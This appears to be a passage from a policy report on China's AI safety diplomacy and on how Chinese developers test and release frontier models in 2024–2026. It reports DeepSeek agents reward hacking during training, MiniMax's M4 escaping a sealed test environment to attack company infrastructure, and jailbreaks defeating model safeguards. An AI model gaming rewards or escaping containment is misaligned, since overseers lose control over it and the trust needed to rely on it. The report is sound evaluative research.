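The idea dates back at least to the 2024 conference, where Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed yellow and red lines along with what he calls the "45-degree law". Under this law, a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. Huo of the NDRC praised this idea in 2025 as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. Zhou announced the idea at one conference and the results at the next, so the laboratory does appear to have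 worked towards a deadline.

A deadline can determine when a product is released without being the reason it was built. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the eve of the 2026 conference, and Huawei used the event to show a new computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Both companies chose a week of international attention, but neither is likely to have built its product because of AI diplomacy.

The February update came out five months before the next conference in Shanghai. India hosted an international AI summit that month, but the researchers said they made the update because AI was advancing so quickly that they had to re-evaluate the risks often. Concordia AI launched the second version of its risk monitor at the 2026 conference, but had already published a quarterly report from the platform in May. Both organisations apparently continue this work when there is no Chinese conference to present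 it at.

Diplomacy could still have had a smaller effect. The prospect of a large foreign audience may have persuaded the laboratory to test more models, finish sooner or publish in English, and any of these would make diplomacy a driver. Evidence of such an effect might be an internal schedule built around the conference, or a grant that required results by July. Without such evidence, the timing shows little more than that the laboratory values the conference as a place to present its work.

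### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

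WAICO is the institution that came most directly out of the diplomacy that began in 2023. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling it a "natural development" of the Initiative. WAICO is a sensible place to look for the Initiative's call for a testing system, if that call survived anywhere.

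The official summary of the agreement does not mention testing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in its notice of the signing ceremony, gives the aims as promoting international cooperation and governance and keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a regional communications body with six members in WAICO, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source. The technical standards could include methods for testing dangerous abilities, but they could just as well be about data formats.

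The first concrete offers were about access to AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI-powered weather warning system. In August, Graylin was still waiting for WAICO's first substantive work programme.

Several experts commented on WAICO that month in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Veronika Blablová thinks that, on the evidence so far, WAICO mostly brings together activities China was already carrying out with individual countries. She hopes rather than expects that it will encourage more rigorous safety testing. This could make AI safer worldwide, because some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19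 expects WAICO's influence to be slower, since organisations that train officials and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as good practice. That could eventually include testing, but he is concerned that WAICO will spread state control of information.

Chinese scholars close to this diplomacy also emphasise access. A Fudan University team led by Yao (2026) reviewed the year since the Action Plan in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report for a forum at the 2026 conference. Its summary presents China's follow-up mainly as open-source models, training, infrastructure and industrial projects. It includes safety evaluation tools among several things that richer and poorer countries should develop together.

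WAICO would also be poorly suited to the mutual recognition of safety tests that the Action Plan proposed. The proposal was for leading AI countries, and the United States, the other country with the most advanced developers, does not belong to WAICO. Governments that rely on Chinese models could still use WAICO to ask for evidence that the models are safe. This would put some commercial pressure on developers, but there is no sign yet that any member has asked.

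Graylin heard support in Shanghai for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several people raised the idea without prompting, but they suggested linking it to the United Nations rather than WAICO.

### Access to models before release

Shanghai AI Lab has much of the expertise that a national evaluator would need. It trains its own InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo writes in Graylin and colleagues' report that this experience matters because a thorough evaluation can require a model's internal data and earlier versions saved during training, which people who build models know how to work with.

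But the laboratory has no known legal power to demand a model from another company before release. Triolo finds little public evidence that it has such a power over Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that the laboratory's findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Companies also have reason to be wary of volunteering unreleased models, because the laboratory develops its own models and has commercial operations, which make it a potential competitor.

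Zhou's position as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety does not change this, because the group writes standards. It could draft one calling for outside testing before release, but an agency such as CAC would have to make it compulsory. AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from a state centre for evaluating information security. The group therefore has links to parts of the state that companies cannot easily ignore, but nobody has announced plans to use those links to bring about outside testing.

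For now, the laboratory can download open-weight models only after they are public, which is too late to stop a dangerous one from spreading. For closed models, it depends on the access the developer offers. Alibaba has already kept some of its models more closed, and laboratory leaders told Graylin that this was a business decision.

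## What Chinese developers test and publish

Shanghai AI Lab often cannot test a model until it is released, so the developers' own reports are the main record of testing before release. Between 2023 and late 2026, the seven leading Chinese developers reported a fair amount about harmful content and a little about requests for help with weapons or hacking. They reported almost nothing about how much help their models could give if the models did not refuse.

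Capability tests, such as Shanghai AI Lab's exercise with flawed laboratory protocols, measure what a model can do, and they are needed alongside safeguard tests, which measure how often it declines dangerous requests. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain enough knowledge to be dangerous once somebody gets past the refusals. Refusal rates are least informative for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. Many Chinese companies prefer this kind of release. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, at least seven developers in China release highly capable systems with open weights.

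### Content tests in the early model reports

DeepSeek's January 2024 report on its first large language model already had a section on safety. A team wrote 2,400 questions on subjects such as discrimination, trade secrets, illegal behaviour and other people's legal rights, and judged well over 90 percent of the model's answers safe. These subjects are close to the categories in the standard behind CAC's filing system.

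In its June 2024 report on GLM-4, Zhipu used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test whose topics include offensive language, bias, mental health and illegal activities. It used the test again for GLM-4.5 in August 2025. Picking the safe answer from a list is much easier than resisting a determined user, so a high score is weak evidence even that a model's safeguards work.

Alibaba's July 2024 Qwen2 report compared how often models gave harmful answers about illegal activities, fraud, pornography and privacy in several languages. Qwen2 did about as well as GPT-4. The May 2025 Qwen3 report had no such comparison. That September, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Other developers can use it as a safeguard, but it is not a test of how dangerous Qwen itself is.

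Every company with a public chatbot already had to prepare similar questions for CAC, so developers did not need a diplomatic text to prompt any of these reports.

### DeepSeek's safety evaluation in *Nature*

DeepSeek went well beyond this in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The safety evaluation in the supplementary material had four main parts:

- six public safety benchmarks, with results for American models and Alibaba's Qwen alongside R1's
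- 1,120 questions of DeepSeek's own, in Chinese and English
- a comparison across 50 languages
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals

DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Jailbreaks sharply increased the share of unsafe answers. DeepSeek's own service did much better because it adds a filter that checks conversations for risk, but people who download the weights have no such filter unless they build one.

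One of the six benchmarks, HarmBench, includes requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, so the evaluation touched on catastrophic risk, but it measured only safeguards. DeepSeek's researchers conceded that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. They did not measure how much more workable the plans became, which is the purpose of a capability test.

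The reason for this evaluation is unusually well documented. According to a *Nature* editorial, the referees pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests, and DeepSeek's researchers added a section in response on how they had evaluated R1 and how it compared with its rivals. Peer review thus led DeepSeek to publish its safety evaluation, and perhaps to run some of the tests.

Outsiders have been more critical of DeepSeek's safeguards. Two weeks after the paper came out, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. An American agency has an interest in unflattering results for a Chinese rival, but DeepSeek's own tests also found vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

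A later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a similar weakness. In its *Security Stress Test*, the American safety organisation FAR.AI found the model's safeguards so easy to break that people with little skill could get harmful content at scale. DeepSeek cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

### DeepSeek's agents that game their rewards

In September 2026 DeepSeek published findings more closely related to loss of control. Developers train AI agents by giving them tasks and rewarding success, but an agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on one of its newer models, DeepSeek's researchers write that they "frequently observe" agents attempting this during training, and that other agents crash their environment by accident.

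*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of sealed environments in which this training takes place. The paper lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an author, which helped it attract press coverage. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) led with agents exploiting loopholes. DeepSeek now restricts which files and networks agents can reach, but its researchers do not expect to solve the problem completely, according to 克雷西 (2026) in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*.

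DeepSeek was candid in publishing this. The behaviour is a small, real example of AI systems working around limits people set for them, and TC260 described similar cases in its framework that same month. But DeepSeek came across it while building infrastructure, not while testing whether an agent could escape control in a way that mattered outside the company, and it set no threshold for holding back a model. It also had a strong reason to deal with the problem regardless of diplomacy, because cheating teaches agents the wrong skills and server crashes cost money.

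### Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent

Moonshot had signed neither set of safety commitments when it published its report on Kimi K2 in July 2025, but the report has one of the more relevant safety sections in this record. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot tested safeguards but not capabilities. It used the open-source tool Promptfoo to generate hostile prompts and compared K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The prompts covered topics including cybercrime and chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons, and the methods ranged from plain requests to jailbreaks that build up over several turns. Moonshot reported pass rates only by broad category, so readers cannot tell how K2 did on biological weapons alone.

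MiniMax, by contrast, signed both sets of commitments, but its June 2025 report on the M1 model covered efficiency and performance and had no comparable safety section. In 2026, it found that M4 could escape a sealed test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. This finding is the clearest sign that any of the seven has tested for dangerous capabilities. The public learned of it from a Global Times article, which is a poor substitute for a test report. To compare its own model, another laboratory would need to know how much help M4 had, how often it succeeded and what defences it faced.

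Tencent's record is the thinnest, along with ByteDance's before autumn 2026. Tencent signed the AIIA commitments but has no known published results on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its main 2024 technical report, on Hunyuan-Large, focused on how the company built the model and how well the model performed.

### ByteDance's new safety department

On 13 October 2026, news emerged that Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, was setting up a department called Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes the department's job as making agents safer and preventing risks from advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It cites an internal email promising continued investment in safety assessments, alignment training, protective mechanisms and risk monitoring. That job description is far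 more specific about catastrophic risks than the AIIA commitments, which ByteDance's cloud arm signed in December 2024.

Yan Lin heads the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who leads ByteDance's work on large models, according to Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门* (2026). Yan previously ran alignment for the models behind Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Caixin explains that alignment in such a product affects whether answers comply with content rules, how good they are, and what values they express. Under Yan, the department could drift back towards that work, though reporting directly to Wu should help it be heard if a test goes badly.

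ByteDance planned to hire ten AI safety researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed unit promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. Seed also said it would seek independent testing, but it announced no evaluator, model or date. Such testing could matter more than the hiring, because outside evaluators in China have no known right to see a closed model before release, and ByteDance could give them access voluntarily.

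Seed's stated reason was commercial. In its recruitment post, Seed described safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether models can be deployed at scale.

The Shanghai newspaper The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a standalone safety department. If that is right, the first such department came almost two years after companies promised specialised safety teams in the AIIA pledge. Companies may still have kept that promise through smaller teams inside other departments.

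The new department is also easy to confuse with one ByteDance formed two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the earlier department as growing out of a data team. It mostly finds, generates, cleans and checks training data.

### Where each developer stands

The table shows each company's grade on the five levels of practice. A safeguard test counts as a catastrophic-risk test if it includes requests about weapons or serious cyberattacks, but the table includes a note that the test measured only safeguards. Tests by outsiders do not count toward a company's grade.

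| Developer | Pledges signed | Most relevant test it made public | What the test covered | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AIIA, December 2024 | R1 evaluation, September 2025 | Refusals and jailbreaks | 4, safeguards only |
| Moonshot | None by January 2026 | Kimi K2 report, July 2025 | Refusals and jailbreaks | 4, safeguards only |
| MiniMax | AIIA, December 2024; Seoul, February 2025 | M4 finding, 2026 | Hacking and escape from a test environment | 3, with only an outline public |
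| Zhipu | Seoul, May 2024; AIIA, December 2024 | GLM-4.5 report, August 2025 | Multiple-choice questions on content and conduct | 2 |
| Alibaba | AIIA, December 2024 | Qwen2 report, July 2024 | Harmful content | 2 |
| ByteDance | AIIA, December 2024 | None known | Department announced in October 2026 | 2 |
| Tencent | AIIA, December 2024 | None known | None known | 2 |

The grades leave out Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's hacking abilities. Both came in 2026 and could raise the companies' grades.

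Whether a company has signed a pledge does not predict much about what it tests and publishes. Moonshot signed nothing and published a relevant test, while Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, published only content tests in its main reports up to 2025. Executives' public statements are no better a guide. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's Liang and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have both recently emphasised safety evaluation when speaking about artificial general intelligence. Such statements are level one, and the two companies are at different levels in practice.

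### What the AI Safety Index graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave three of the seven a grade. Seven experts reviewed public material and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and graded nine companies on the American scale from A+ to F:

| Domain | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Best of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
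| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The risk assessment grade is the closest to catastrophic-risk testing. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps real people do harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Reviewers were supposed to grade tests that companies had run on their current flagship models, so promises earned no credit, and DeepSeek could expect little in 2026 for an evaluation of R1.

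Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where they beat Meta, which got a D-. DeepSeek's best grade was a D-, which it got for both current harms and information sharing. These results are roughly what one would expect, since China requires companies to test for harmful content but leaves catastrophic risk to them. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Mistral came last.

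The reviewers gave Alibaba credit for disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They found Z.ai the most transparent of the three Chinese companies, and it was the only one of them to answer the institute's survey. But according to the index, both companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation, not "independent safety leadership", and leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

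The index lists no published safety framework for Z.ai, although the same institute had listed one as published in November 2025. The reviewers may have decided that the earlier document did not amount to a full framework. The index uses the same wording for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the entry may not reflect a close look at Z.ai. Either way, it now seems doubtful that Z.ai had caught up with the Western signatories of the Seoul commitments.

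DeepSeek's grade fell from D in the previous edition to F, Z.ai's fell from D to D-, and Alibaba's stayed at D-. I would not read much into Z.ai's drop, since the institute added two indicators and averages the grades of a small panel. The index did not include Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

### What the Frontier AI Risk Monitor measures

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is better suited to following models over time, because it runs the same kinds of tests on all of them. Concordia AI introduced it in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The report covered 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI called the monitor the first platform of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic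 risks, and argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks.

For each kind of risk, the monitor combines two scores into a risk index. The capability score is higher if a model is better at tasks that could be dangerous, and the safety score is higher if it refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly. The index is highest for a capable model with weak safeguards. It can therefore rise when a developer releases a more capable model with the same safeguards.

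The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding covers developers in several countries, not only in China, but it fits the Chinese record, in which the published tests are mostly about refusals. A company that has spent years training its chatbot to refuse forbidden topics can add malware and pathogens to the list. Keeping an agent within its permissions when nobody is monitoring it is a different kind of problem, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that more restrictions help only up to a point.

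Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes in the platform, since a new version may use harder tests or a different scale. But such changes are unlikely to explain most of it, given how much better models had become at hacking that year.

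By 2026, outsiders had published far more about the dangerous capabilities of Chinese models than the companies that made them had. This outside work includes the monitor, Shanghai AI Lab's study of 18 models and CAICT's ratings of coding models.

### Tests that companies may keep private

Companies may well test more than they publish. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the source was right, it chose to publish only its safeguard tests.

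DeepSeek's work on agents makes this more plausible. According to 克雷西, its training environments include security exercises with attackers and defenders. Any developer that trains agents on such exercises can see how good they are at hacking, whether or not it calls this a safety test.

Developers have respectable reasons not to publish test results. A detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help attackers and, if the model is open-weight, show them which one to download. A bad result could also scare off customers or attract a regulator's attention, and no rule in China requires companies to publish. But these reasons only partly explain the silence. A developer can state that it tested whether a model helps with biological weapons, and whether the model stayed below its threshold, without revealing anything useful to attackers. Alibaba and DeepSeek could also have described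 their testing in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but did not.

The levels in the table are minimums, because outsiders cannot tell whether companies such as Tencent do no testing or test in secret. The difference is of limited importance in judging whether diplomacy worked, since private tests do little to show foreign governments that China's calls for testing apply at home.

### How the dates compare with the diplomatic texts

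DeepSeek's first safety section came out about three months after the Initiative, but it covered the content risks that regulators were already checking. Zhipu published its GLM-4 results in June 2024, shortly before the Declaration. Alibaba published its Qwen2 results less than two weeks after the Declaration, which was too soon for the company to have designed a test in response and written up the results. Neither set of results covered catastrophic risk in any depth.

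The tests that Moonshot and DeepSeek published in the summer of 2025, within two months of the Action Plan, are weak evidence of its influence. Moonshot had released K2 about two weeks before the plan. *Nature* received DeepSeek's paper in February 2025 and accepted it on 17 July, nine days before the plan, so the referees had already asked for the safety section and received it. The Initiative and the Declaration were old enough to have influenced both companies, but neither text mentions jailbreaks or refusals.

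ByteDance's timing best fits a diplomatic cause. The company announced its department three months after Xi warned in Shanghai about loss of control and the 2026 Chair's Statement called on leading AI companies to be prudent. But the announcement also came a month after TC260's third framework and during talks between China and the United States about AI guardrails, which AsiaOne mentions as background. We can't tell from the date alone which of these ByteDance was responding to, if any.

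## Release decisions in 2026: GLM-5.3 and Kimi

In 2026 two Chinese developers changed releases because of concerns about the models' hacking abilities. Zhipu, whose international brand is Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a new Kimi model in October. These are the best candidates so far for level five of the five levels of practice, in which a developer changes a release because of a test result. Both companies gave the hacking abilities as their reason, and neither is known to have cited the Initiative, the Action Plan or the 2026 Chair's Statement.

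### How Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai had published the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2, on launch day, 16 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing that model on 8 July. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

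Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model was immediately available through Z.ai's services, but the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

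The stated reason was the model's own performance. In Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". This was only partly a surprise, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the unplanned part was how much better the model became at exploitation, which means turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Z.ai's scores show the difference:

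| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find vulnerabilities in source code | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks on real vulnerabilities | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than its predecessor at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them, but it was still well behind the leading American models at exploitation. The ExploitGym comparison is rough because, as the Italian IT company noze points out in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed and took the American scores from other sources.

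These are capability tests, which Chinese developers had rarely published before. Z.ai put the model inside each test environment and blocked almost all internet access so that it couldn't look up answers. The company also described its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. But the only dangerous abilities it measured were in hacking, and the model card has no results on biological or chemical weapons or on loss of control.

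Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The stated reason matters more than the delay, because a gap of this length can have an ordinary explanation. In July Moonshot had left 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights.

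### What changed before the weights came out

Sources conflict on when the delay ended. According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early. But DeepLearning.AI's article, which mentions a smaller model that Z.ai released on 26 August, still lists the GLM-5.3 weights as due. The delay therefore lasted between 11 days and the promised two weeks.

It is even less clear what Z.ai did with the time. DeepLearning.AI describes the review as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, but the model card includes no findings from the review and no account of what changed because of it. The hacking scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the company left the model's hacking ability alone or it did not repeat the tests on the released version. Better refusals would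 help on Z.ai's own service but would do little to prevent misuse of downloaded copies.

Z.ai had also promised that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", which left little room to act on a bad result from the review. The company could have extended the delay, but it had not specified a score that would make it do so, even though it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to set such thresholds.

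Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. For GLM-5.3, it added a condition that companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Because the condition does not restrict criminal groups or small hosting companies, it looks more like a way for Z.ai to control how the largest cloud companies profit from its work than a safety measure.

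Z.ai acknowledged in its post on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main version more than 94,000 times, and others had published compressed copies that run on smaller machines.

The delay may still have helped defenders. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Maintainers who fixed serious flaws before the weights came out would have been safer. Nobody has published how many did, and two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software.

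Z.ai defended releasing the weights by arguing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces". Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, provided a good example when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on American models blocked its requests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view on 17 August, warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman runs a competitor, but OpenAI also had recent experience of the danger, because its own models were involved in the break-in that Hugging Face investigated.

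Z.ai also had commercial reasons to publish. Li Zixuan, who works on product strategy there, said in a 2025 interview that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai could enter that market only by being open (quoted in Cheung and Wang 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). A permanent restriction would therefore have hurt Z.ai's business much more than a two-week delay did.

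The arrangement resembles American practice more than anything in China's diplomatic texts, none of which proposes releasing a model in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai either copied the idea of vetted access or arrived at it independently, but it dropped the restriction on the weights within days. In the statements that Axios and eWeek quote, the company talks about security flaws and defenders, not about Chinese policy.

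GLM-5.3 barely reaches level five. A test result changed its release date but, as far as outsiders can tell, little about the model.

### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai treated the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently, publishing its weights under the MIT licence on 26 August, the same day it announced the model. Users had already been trying it under the anonymous name Ox Alpha. Flash has 321 billion parameters, against 753 billion for the main model. By 2 September, people had downloaded it 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the main model.

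Smaller models are usually less capable at hacking, so Z.ai may have had good reason to release Flash without the delay. But Z.ai has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Flash fell below one or whether Z.ai did not review it in the same way. This gap is serious because Flash is popular, and far more people could misuse it.

### Kimi K3 and the British and American test

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were due, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking abilities. They published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

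*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. But on ExploitBench, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average when testers switched off their safeguards. Z.ai's score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 does not contradict this, because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

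For an open-weight model, the finding about ability matters more than the one about safeguards. Moonshot could have used the ability finding to argue that publishing the weights would add little to what attackers could already do. There is no public sign that it made this argument or changed anything in response to the assessment. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment came out.

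That was also ten days after the 2026 Chair's Statement called on leading AI companies to be prudent and deploy frontier models safely. Kimi K3 would have been an obvious place to see any immediate effect of the statement on companies. But Moonshot could have found support for its decision in the same week's diplomacy. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi, in the speech that warned about loss of control, urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

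Officials apparently did not object either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the open distribution of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang one possible reason in July: few people have the computing power to use such a model at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument addresses only the danger to China, and an attacker could harm a foreign hospital or power company with much less computing power.

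### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more cautious with its next major model. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice environments used later in training. It kept the material on general coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

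This limits what the model can do rather than how people may use it. It suits open weights better than refusals do, because training away a refusal does not restore knowledge the model never had. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model to hack, but that takes more work than removing refusals.

Moonshot measured the effect of the restrictions by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the restricted model scored 81.0 percent and the other 90.5 percent. The restricted model failed twice as often but still did better than Kimi K3. General coding skill evidently carries over to hacking, so removing the obvious material only partly reduces a model's hacking ability.

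Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to a threshold, but it is relative to the strongest model anywhere, so it rises whenever an American laboratory makes progress. Each year's model could be much more dangerous than the last and still pass. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, would not rise with the frontier.

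The case for level five is strong but incomplete. Moonshot changed the model much more than Z.ai did and published a measure of the change, but it has not said which result, if any, persuaded it to remove the data. It may have acted on a general worry about AI hacking and run the comparison afterwards to check whether the filtering had worked.

The announcement came eight days after China proposed export controls that cover some hacking tools. Moonshot could hardly have filtered the data and trained a model of about three trillion parameters in that time, so the published draft did not cause the decision, though the company may have heard earlier what was coming. On 20 October China's commerce ministry was also objecting to an American order that told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that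 the ministry assured foreigners that Chinese AI companies were committed to safe and reliable services. Moonshot had good reason to want to look responsible abroad that week, but the dispute also came too late to explain how it had trained the model.

### China's export controls on AI

The government was already considering restrictions on Chinese models before the July conference. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also suggested using the National Security Law against anyone who leaks or steals AI technology. They therefore seem to have been at least as worried about losing secrets as about misuse.

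On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies, with 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. The main provisions on AI are as follows:

| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that generates and alters malware |
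| Export restricted | AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities; designs for some advanced AI chips |
| Not controlled | Access through websites, apps and other online services; technology already public through open source or academic papers |

The ministry gave both safety and security reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted partly to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software and could threaten critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) puts more emphasis on keeping core technology in the country. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted there, wanted to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. Officially, the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

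The exemptions suggest that keeping technology at home was the stronger motive. The draft exempts online services, even though a foreign hacker can misuse a model through one without having the weights. It does control the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, since a competitor might obtain the technology that way. The ban on exporting malware generators is a real safety measure, but it covers only one danger, and the parts of the draft that officials emphasised do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

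The effect on future open-weight releases is less certain. The draft excludes technology that is already public, but that exclusion would not cover a model before its first release. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some first releases might need a licence. If so, officials could ask for test results before granting one. Concordia AI nonetheless headlined its October analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". Public comments closed on 15 November.

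None of the official reasons in these reports refers to the Initiative, the Action Plan or the Chair's Statement. The concern about critical infrastructure matches point 8 of the Chair's Statement, but both could have come from alarm about Anthropic's Mythos. AsiaOne says Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

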